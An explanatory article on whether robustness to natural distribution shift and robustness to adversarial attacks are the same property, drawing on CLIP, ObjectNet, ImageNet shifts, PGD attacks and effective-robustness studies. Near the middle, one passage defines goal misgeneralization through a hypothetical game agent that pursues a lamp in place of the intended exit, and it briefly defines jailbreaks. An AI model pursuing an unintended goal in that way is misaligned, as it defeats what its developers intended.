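# Robustness to Natural Distribution Shift and Robustness to Adversaries: Are They the Same Property?

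## What are natural robustness and adversarial robustness?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from those it was trained on. Researchers study two main kinds. Natural robustness concerns inputs that differ because of ordinary changes in circumstances, such as a different hospital, camera or season. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has chosen to make the model fail. It is an open question whether a model with natural robustness will also have adversarial robustness, and the answer determines how far a good result on a test of one is evidence about the other. Much of the existing evidence comes from image classifiers, which are programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "teapot".

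### One classifier, two failures

CLIP is an image model trained on over 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short captions, such as "This is a photo of a teapot" and "This is a photo of a chair", and returning the label whose caption matches best. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one version of CLIP on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified 59.75% of them correctly, compared with 33.28% on another collection called ObjectNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 1.14% when an attack program could change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, which is a single step of brightness on an ordinary screen and too small for a person to notice.

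ObjectNet, by contrast, is hard because its objects appear in places and positions where people seldom photograph them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. They chose the background, rotation and viewpoint at random, and did not alter the pixels to cause mistakes.

(The gap between 59.75% and 33.28% is not a perfectly clean measurement, since the two collections do not cover the same categories. Barbu and colleagues got round this by scoring six older classifiers only on the 113 categories that both share, and still found a drop of 40–45%. Some of that is plain clutter: a reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), found that models did around 20–30% better when they saw the object by itself instead of the whole scene.)

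### Shifted data and edited data

A model's training distribution is the source of its training examples, treated as a process that could produce unlimited labelled examples. In-distribution (ID) data are new examples from that source, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. For a classifier trained on ImageNet's training photographs, ImageNet's test photographs are ID and ObjectNet's are OOD. Whether an image is ID or OOD depends on the model as well as the image. CLIP learned from captioned web images, so strictly speaking even ImageNet is somewhat OOD for CLIP.

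A natural distribution shift is a change in the data that arises from differences in the world or in how the data was collected, without anyone editing inputs to cause errors. A synthetic shift comes from modifying existing inputs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, and its synthetic shifts include noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial perturbations. Every attack on the pixels of an existing photograph is therefore a synthetic shift, but most synthetic shifts are not attacks. For example, a blur filter changes a picture in the same way regardless of which model will classify it.

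The ObjectNet results of 2019 are now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists 87.6% accuracy on ObjectNet and 85.9% on ImageNet for a very large model called LiT-22B, and *TuringViT* (2026) reports 75.3% to 84.4% on ObjectNet for the models it compares. Harder tests still show gaps between ID and OOD accuracy. On 24 visual tasks such as jigsaw completion and point counting, *AdaLoop* (2026) reports 92.6% ID and 80.6% OOD accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 71.3% and 48.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

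### The two quantities in symbols

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its right label, $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for some new distribution. Accuracy under a natural shift is then

$$A_{\text{nat}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\,f(x)=y\,\big]$$

The notation $(x,y)\sim Q$ means drawing one labelled photograph at random from $Q$, and $\Pr$ is the probability that the classifier's label $f(x)$ is correct. This probability is an average over the new distribution, and testers estimate it as the fraction of correct labels on a sample.

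Accuracy under attack is

$$A_{\text{adv}}(f,\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,f(x')=y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

Here $x'$ is an altered version of $x$, the double bars measure the distance between them, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. The classifier succeeds on a photograph only if it correctly labels every version within that distance. This is the same as replacing each photograph with the version within distance $\varepsilon$ that is worst for the classifier, then scoring as usual.

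$A_{\text{adv}}$ can never exceed ordinary accuracy on $P$, because the unmodified photograph is always one of the versions the adversary can choose. $A_{\text{nat}}$ can exceed it if $Q$ is easier than $P$. The two measures can also be combined by replacing $P$ with $Q$ in the formula for $A_{\text{adv}}$, so that the adversary attacks photographs that are already unfamiliar. Xing and colleagues did this with CLIP on ObjectNet and found an accuracy of 0.12%.

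Estimates of $A_{\text{nat}}$ and $A_{\text{adv}}$ also err in different ways. An estimate of $A_{\text{nat}}$ can be too high or too low by chance, depending on the sample. Measuring $A_{\text{adv}}$ exactly would require checking every possible $x'$, which is infeasible for a real photograph, so testers use a program to search for an $x'$ that the model gets wrong. The search can fail even when such an $x'$ exists, so measured accuracy under attack tends to be too high. For example, TGA-ZSR, one of the defended versions of CLIP that Xing and colleagues tested, kept 37.93% accuracy on average over 14 datasets against a common attack called PGD, but only 0.07% against AutoAttack, a battery of several different attacks.

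(PGD, projected gradient descent, works by calculating which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, taking a step in that direction, trimming the result back to within $\varepsilon$ and repeating.)

### Measuring distance

The value of $\varepsilon$ has no meaning until one says how to measure distance, and two measures dominate. Take a grey picture of only three pixels, with brightness (100, 100, 100) on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and two ways of altering it:

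| Altered picture | Changes | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (102, 102, 102) | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | √(4+4+4) ≈ 3.46 |
| (103, 100, 100) | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | √9 = 3 |

The ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2 can brighten every pixel by 2 but cannot change any pixel by 3. An ℓ2 budget of 3 allows a change of 3 to one pixel, but brightening the whole picture by 2 would exceed it.

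The two measures differ much more in a real photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing every one of them by 1/255 (with brightness now on a scale from 0 to 1) gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in its tests. The change is three times that budget, although its ℓ∞ distance is as small as an ordinary image file permits.

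Neither measure matches human eyesight very well. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left changes many of its pixel values a lot, though nobody would notice the difference. A photograph of a different chair in a different bedroom is far from the original by either measure. Natural shifts like ObjectNet lie entirely outside the region that an attacker may search under the usual budgets, so a high $A_{\text{adv}}$ does not logically imply a high $A_{\text{nat}}$. Any correlation between the two would be a result of how models learn.

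### Attackers, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched for in order to make a model fail. Accuracy under attack is only meaningful together with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and how much computation they can use. For CLIP's 1.14%, the attacker knows the model's internal weights, may change each colour value by 1/255 and can run ten steps of PGD. Liu and colleagues also test attackers who cannot see inside the target model. These attackers build adversarial examples against a different model and rely on them to fool the target too.

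Attacks on language models often have no $\varepsilon$ bound. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes an attack in which the attacker cannot see the model's workings and is limited to about twenty queries, but may write any text.

The standard defence for image models is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that a program attacks afresh during training. In symbols:

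$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The letter $w$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training distribution. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the altered picture with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even those pictures get a low loss. The attack has to be repeated whenever the weights change, because a picture that had a high loss under the old weights may have a low loss under the new ones.

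The protection depends on the attacker's budget. Xing and colleagues trained several versions of CLIP against changes of 1/255. One of them, PMG-AFT, had an average accuracy of 34.87% at that budget and 4.00% when the budget was raised to 4/255.

### Two differences that people run together

"Natural versus adversarial" sounds like one contrast. It contains at least two.

One difference is that natural robustness concerns the average case and adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Suppose a simple classifier adds up $d$ pixel values, each with a positive or negative weight of the same size $w$, and each value can move up or down by $\varepsilon$. If the moves are random, most of them cancel, and the total typically changes by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every move push the total in the same direction, changing it by $\varepsilon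 w d$. That is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger, or about 388 times for 150,528 values. Deep networks are not this simple, but *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the same contrast in them: fooling most networks takes a lot of random noise, but for virtually any input some tiny, well-aimed change is enough.

The other difference is whether someone chooses the shift before or after seeing the model. Barbu and colleagues did not design ObjectNet around the mistakes of a particular classifier, whereas PGD cannot start without a model to search against.

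These two differences usually occur together, which is why people confuse them, but they don't have to. A tester might notice that a classifier does badly in kitchens and collect a thousand random kitchen photographs. The tester has chosen that shift after seeing the model, but the score is still an ordinary average. ImageNet-A is a similar case. It contains unedited photographs from the web, selected because one particular classifier, a ResNet-50, got them wrong. The test set is therefore adversarial for that ResNet-50, but a fixed collection for any other model. Taori and colleagues found that more accurate models quickly closed the accuracy gap, so much of the test set's difficulty was specific to the ResNet-50.

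Taori and colleagues also tested a worst case without editing any images. They took short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to people and scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst. The frames are all natural, and only the scoring is adversarial. ImageNet-V, which Liu and colleagues count among their real-world shifts, also mixes the two, since its pictures show objects from viewpoints that an attack program found. When an experiment reports that "adversarial" and "natural" robustness agree or disagree, it helps to check which of the two differences it varied.

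### Core features and spurious features

The usual explanation for why a model fails on a chair in a strange room distinguishes core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data.

Suppose a classifier has to tell gulls from sparrows, and 95 of every 100 gulls in its training photographs have the sea behind them, while 95 of every 100 sparrows have trees or grass. Beak shape is a core feature, and the background is a spurious one. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on new ID photographs, and we could not tell from that score that it ignored the birds. It would fail on gulls photographed in a car park. Barbu and colleagues randomised backgrounds because the kind of object and the background are correlated in ordinary collections.

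Spurious features might also explain why attacks succeed. An attacker with a budget of 1/255 cannot add a sea behind a sparrow, so these features would have to be faint patterns that correlate with "gull" in the training data and that people do not see. Whether these faint features are related to the visible ones is a separate question that needs evidence.

### What "the same property" could mean

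People who call natural and adversarial robustness the same property may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is rather weak evidence for the others.

People who call the two the same property may mean that the same models score well on both. One can check this by ranking a large number of models by $A_{\text{nat}}$ and by $A_{\text{adv}}$, then comparing the rankings. If the rankings agree, testers could run whichever test is easier to run. But the rankings could also agree simply because newer and larger models do better at everything. To guard against this, Taori and colleagues first take a model's OOD accuracy and subtract the OOD accuracy that its ID accuracy would predict. They call the difference effective robustness.

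Or they may mean that the same training improves both. Testing this requires changing how a model is trained and measuring both kinds of robustness before and after. PMG-AFT, the adversarial training method above, raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs from 1.14% to 39.42%. But it cut CLIP's accuracy on untouched ObjectNet photographs from 33.28% to 21.47%, even though accuracy on untouched ImageNet photographs rose slightly, to 61.74%. One method on one model doesn't settle the question, but it shows that training that improves robustness to attacks doesn't always improve robustness to natural shift.

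The most ambitious claim is that both failures have the same cause. This could be true even if adversarial training makes natural robustness worse. A classifier might fail in both settings because it relies on spurious features, and adversarial training might reduce its reliance on the faint ones while leaving it just as dependent on backgrounds, or more so. Conversely, two unrelated weaknesses could shrink together as models improve. So neither a ranking of models nor a before-and-after comparison can establish a common cause without an account of what the model uses to reach its answers.

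The same uncertainty affects safety tests of systems that act and converse. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, suppose that a game-playing program always found the exit beside a green lamp in training. If someone moves the lamp, the program might get past every obstacle but go to the lamp instead of the exit.

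Manipulation is when a person or program actively tries to make a model misbehave, and a manipulation test is a test built on such attempts. The best-known form of manipulation against language models is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model do what it was trained to refuse.

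## How well does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy after a natural shift?

For many natural shifts, ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after the shift almost perfectly. This makes natural robustness harder to identify. If a new classifier beats an old one by 5 points on ImageNet and also does better on unfamiliar photographs, it may be more robust, or it may just be a better classifier. Most of the evidence comes from image models built before 2024. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the method of measuring robustness that came from this work.

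### Thousands of models on a few lines

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to see how ordinary accuracy relates to accuracy after a natural shift. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on one source and tested each model on fresh examples from that source (ID) and on examples from another source (OOD). They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The models ranged from the best deep networks of the time to much older techniques such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by looking up the most similar pictures in the training set.

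Classical theory gives little reason to expect a pattern in such a plot. Its guarantees have the form

$$|\,\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)\,| \le d(D, D')$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the two distributions and $d$ is a measure of how far apart they are. If $d$ is 0.2, a model with 80% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 60% to 100%, and so could every other model with the same ID score. The points might fill a wide band.

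In fact they fell close to straight lines:

| Training data (ID) | New data (OOD) | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the same collection process | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of ImageNet's collection process | 219 | 0.996 |
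| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from other camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

(R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. At 1, every model would sit exactly on the line.)

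This pattern is called accuracy on the line. It has exceptions, including tissue slides from a new hospital, where the models' accuracies hardly followed a line.

The lines generally lie below the diagonal, so the models do worse on the new data even though their scores are predictable. Taori and colleagues point out that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so the new pictures are not simply harder for everyone.

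### Rescaling the axes

The lines are much straighter when both axes use a scale called the probit. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$. The probit of an accuracy is the $z$ at which that share equals the accuracy, written $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The line is then

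$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

with a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ that depend on the pair of datasets.

The rescaling is there because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Going from 50% to 60% is fairly easy, but going from 90% to 100% means removing every error. On the probit scale, the step from 50% to 60% is the same size as the step from 90% to 93.8%, and 100% is infinitely far away. Some researchers use the logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which has nearly the same shape and gives similar results.

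### What moves a model along the line

Miller and colleagues also varied one factor at a time and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They changed model size and training settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random samples of between 1% and 80% of the data. These changes affected the models' accuracy but not the line relating accuracy on the two datasets, and R² was 0.99 in each experiment.

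A large network stopped early in training and a small one trained to the end should have nearly the same out-of-distribution accuracy if their in-distribution accuracies match. This is surprising if one expects some designs to be inherently better at handling unfamiliar data. For these shifts, better designs raised accuracy both in and out of distribution, and there was little sign that any design improved out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicted.

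### A toy theory of the line

Why would such different models line up? Miller and colleagues offer a candidate explanation that one can work through in a few lines.

Suppose there are two equally common categories, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and it comes from a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on $\mu$ for one category and on $-\mu$ for the other, with spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

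$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the original difference between the categories, $\gamma$ scales the width of the clouds, and $\Delta$ is a random direction in which the centre moves by an amount $\beta$. The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight from its list $\theta$, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total.

For inputs with $y=+1$, that total follows a bell curve with mean $\theta\cdot\mu$ and spread $\sigma\|\theta\|$. The classifier is right whenever the total is positive, so

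$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

Putting the shifted centre and spread into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term is how far a given classifier deviates from that line. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. When the input dimension $d$ is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. The cosine is then typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the deviation nearly vanishes.

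This depends entirely on $\Delta$ being independent of $\theta$. Suppose $\alpha=\gamma=1$, $\beta=\sigma$, the input has 150,528 numbers (as in a 224 by 224 colour photograph), and a classifier has 80% ID accuracy. If $\Delta$ is random, OOD accuracy will be within about 0.2 points of 80% at least 95% of the time. If someone who has seen the classifier points a $\Delta$ of the same size straight against its weights, the cosine is −1 and accuracy falls to 43.7%. In this toy model, natural and adversarial shifts differ only in whether someone chose the direction after looking at the classifier, and good ID accuracy protects only against natural shifts.

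The theory is far from a full explanation. It covers only two categories and a very simple kind of classifier, although nearest neighbours also followed the line in simulations. The predicted line has no intercept, so a model with 50% ID accuracy should also have 50% OOD accuracy, but the real line for ImageNet-V2 doesn't pass through that point. The theory also doesn't explain why real changes of camera or season should behave like random directions.

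### Effective robustness and relative robustness

If the line tells us what to expect from a model with a given accuracy, we can measure robustness as the departure from it. Taori and colleagues had proposed this a year earlier. They write $\text{acc}_1(f)$ for a model's accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a line to 78 ordinary ImageNet models and let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at standard accuracy $x$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the toy theory). Effective robustness is

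$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

In their example, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted data, but A lost much less. We need a line to find $\rho$, so we use an invented one with slope 1 and intercept −0.3 on the probit scale. For A, the probit of 80% is 0.84. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.54, which converts back to 70.6%. For B, 1.28 becomes 0.98, which converts back to 83.7%.

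| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Invented line predicts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70.6% | +4.4 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 83.7% | −7.7 points |

A did better than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, and B did a lot worse. The comparison isn't very sensitive to the choice of line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line with slope 0.946 and intercept −0.309 to the results of 50 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2. A would be 6.3 points above that line and B 5.7 points below it.

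Effective robustness can mislead when it stands alone. A program that guesses at random among ten equally common categories has 10% accuracy on both tests. The invented line predicts 5.7% for it, so the program earns a $\rho$ of +4.3 points, about as much as A, for being useless in all conditions. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model $f$ after some intervention, then

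$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose a new training method turned B into A. Effective robustness would rise by 12.1 points, but $\tau$ would be −1, because the new model is slightly worse on the data the method was meant to help with. A worthwhile intervention should raise both measures.

### What lifted models above the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 whose makers had tried to make them robust, for instance by distorting the training pictures or by adversarial training. Most of these efforts brought little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts.

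More training data sometimes helped. On shifts such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the best of the highly accurate models were these:

- A network trained on 11,000 of ImageNet's categories instead of the usual 1,000 had a $\rho$ of 2.1 points.
- Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points.
- A network trained with the help of Google's internal collection of 300 million images had 1.1 points.

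But another network trained on the same Google collection had a $\rho$ of −0.23 points. Although it was trained on about 300 times as many images as a standard ImageNet model, it was no more robust than its accuracy would predict.

The gains were larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. Models trained on extra data reached a $\rho$ of up to 29.1 points, again with big differences between models. An augmentation method, which distorts training pictures, reached 11.2 points without extra data, so methods other than adding data can also improve robustness.

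Is it the amount of data or the kind? To find out, Taori and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images, and in another experiment on 500, 250 or 125 of the categories. Accuracy fell each time, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 didn't change. More pictures of the same kind seem to move a model along the line. To lift it off the line, one probably needs pictures of a different kind. (They couldn't rule out that quantity starts to matter only beyond ImageNet's size.)

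Even training on different pictures helps only in some cases. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on each task. These networks were more accurate on the satellite images but stayed on the old line, while on the wildlife photographs they followed a different line. This may be because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with camera traps that point in new directions but helps less with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. This conjecture fits the toy theory, in which a model can leave the line only if its extra training data contain information about the shift.

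### Why CLIP was robust

CLIP, released in 2021, was the first model to rise far above the line on many shifts. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, and CLIP lost about 6. It differed from them in several ways, so nobody could tell which one made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of captions at test time, and CLIP's training objective, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

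Many people suspected that CLIP's robustness came from training on captions. To test this, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 ImageNet images back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written, because no existing dataset had both ImageNet labels and natural captions. They then trained a CLIP-style model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels of the same images. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy after a shift, and neither came near the robustness of the original CLIP.

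They also ran the reverse experiment, trying to get CLIP's robustness without its language training. They used about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training was known to produce robust models. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then taught it categories using the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet category name, which a simple text search can find. This model had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP trained with full captions had 37.9% and 19.9%, so the effective robustness was about the same.

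The other candidate explanations also failed. Earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet had already made training-set size an unlikely cause. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. Changing the captions at test time sometimes raised $\rho$, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses could produce the same rise. The remaining explanation was the kind of images in the training set. Captions had mattered indirectly, because they let CLIP's makers use a huge variety of web images without paying anyone to label them.

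### Which test counts as in-distribution?

Calling CLIP robust is questionable because of how its robustness was measured. Effective robustness compares a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy with its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and ImageNet had been the standard ID test. ImageNet is the right ID test for models trained on it, but it is already somewhat OOD for CLIP, so CLIP's low score there made its accuracy on other OOD tests look impressive.

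In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that changing the in-distribution (ID) test set can reverse which of the same models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million Flickr images, using ImageNet-V2 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. When ImageNet was the ID test, the Flickr models looked more robust because they were above the line relating the ImageNet models' ID and OOD accuracy. When the ID test set was drawn from the Flickr images instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

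Their remedy is to use both ID tests at once. Instead of a line, they fit a plane that predicts OOD accuracy from the two ID accuracies $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

The advantage of CLIP-style models then mostly disappeared. Average effective robustness over four shifts fell from 5.96 points to −0.00 for models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the Flickr models. The plane also fitted the data much better. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 when the comparison included LAION models.

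This doesn't contradict the finding that training data made CLIP robust, but it changes what "robust" means there. On this account, CLIP-style training produces no special ability to handle unfamiliar data. The models do as well on new data as their accuracy on two kinds of familiar data would predict. The distinction may not matter to someone who needs to classify strange photographs, since CLIP's accuracy on them is the same either way, but it matters a lot to anyone who hopes that a model robust to one shift will be robust to the next.

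Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing what every model was trained on. The method also assumes that the two ID tests resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD test.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

A simpler suspicion about CLIP is that its training data included the supposedly unfamiliar pictures. ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, is a big change for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of drawings.

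Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. From a LAION-based training set of about 200 million images, they deleted the 8.3 million that were more similar to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, then retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, still far above the roughly 14% that the ImageNet line predicts. The overlap therefore seems to explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage over that line.

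A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, showed that it was mostly right, at least for drawings. Deleting the close matches to each test sketch had left at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions in the earlier training set. A sketch of a dog might be gone, but CLIP could still learn from sketches of cats and horses.

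This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on those labels, and used the classifiers to extract 57 million natural images from LAION. They then compared a CLIP model trained on these images with one trained on 57 million images chosen at random from LAION. They cleaned the test sets in the same way.

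| CLIP's training images | Accuracy on natural test sets | Accuracy on rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 57 million random | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none, but kept its accuracy when renditions were included. This held at every training set size from 4 to 57 million images, so there is no sign that a model would eventually learn to recognize drawings from more photographs.

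The model trained only on natural pictures kept its advantage on natural shifts, with about the same effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A as CLIP models trained on everything. Drawings in the training set therefore do not explain CLIP's robustness to odd viewpoints and backgrounds. That robustness might come from the wider range of viewpoints and backgrounds in web photographs. This would be the same effect in a form harder to filter out, but nobody has built the filter needed to test it.

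These results also suggest why the two-test method of Shi and colleagues worked so well. A test set sampled from LAION presumably contains some drawings, so accuracy on it partly measures skill at recognizing drawings. Using it as a second ID test would then explain much more of the accuracy on sketches and renditions than of the accuracy on ObjectNet. Consistent with this, adding the LAION test raised R² from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch, but only from 0.849 to 0.906 on ObjectNet.

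### Predicting accuracy without labels

Finding the line for a new shift normally requires labelled examples from the new conditions, but anyone who has those can measure the accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a way around this that uses agreement between models. Two models agree on a picture if they give it the same label, right or wrong, so agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

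"Agreement-on-the-Line" plotted how often pairs of neural networks agree on in-distribution (ID) data against how often they agree on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. When OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. On ImageNet-V2, the slopes were 0.946 for accuracy and 0.972 for agreement. A tester can therefore fit a line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its known ID accuracy. Where agreement followed a line, these estimates were off by an average of 2 percentage points or less. The two lines matched only for neural networks, and there is no good explanation for the match yet.

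A larger trial gave less encouraging results. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting OOD performance without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each method on how well it ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation, and a negative score means the method tended to prefer the worse models. The agreement method scored above 0.7, the level they call effective, on 20 of the 29 datasets, including 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.973 on ObjectNet. However, it scored 0.508 on wildlife photographs, −0.530 on a set of chest X-rays and −0.637 on tissue slides from a new hospital. The failures on medical images are unfortunate because these images are expensive to label and mistakes are serious.

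Most of the other methods also did badly on the X-rays, one of three datasets that test models on the group for which a spurious feature suggests the wrong label. On each of the three, at most one of the ten methods scored above 0.7. In another of these datasets, the task is to classify hair colour, and the training data contain few blond men. Models that have learned to associate blond hair with women misclassify these men with high confidence. Several such models may well agree on the wrong answer, which would make agreement a poor guide to accuracy.

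### Newer vision and language models

Accuracy on the shifted ImageNet tests has risen a lot, and the rise looks like movement along the line plus a small gain above it. Meta's DINOv3 (2025), a vision model that learned from images without labels or captions, has 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 81.4% on ImageNet-V2 and 79.0% on ObjectNet. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to older models predicts 79.4% on ImageNet-V2 at that ImageNet accuracy, so DINOv3 would have a $\rho$ of about +2 points. Google's SigLIP 2, which learned from captions, has 89.1% on ImageNet and 81.6% on ImageNet-V2, for a $\rho$ of about +1 point. These estimates are rough, since ImageNet-V2 exists in several versions and the line comes from models of 2022 or earlier. DINOv3 does as well without captions as SigLIP 2 does with them, which the CLIP experiments would lead us to expect.

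Something like the line exists for language models too. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They used loss instead of accuracy, and plotted each checkpoint's loss on general web text against its loss on question-answering tests. The points followed a smooth curve of the form

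$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that such a model could reach and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve.

They then changed one ingredient at a time. Switching the training text from one web collection to another moved the models to a clearly different curve. Model size, how much text a model reads at once and the training settings hardly changed the curve. Even replacing the transformer, the design behind most language models, with a quite different one called Mamba made little difference. The results for image models were very similar, with the training data determining the curve and almost everything else affecting how far along it a model gets.

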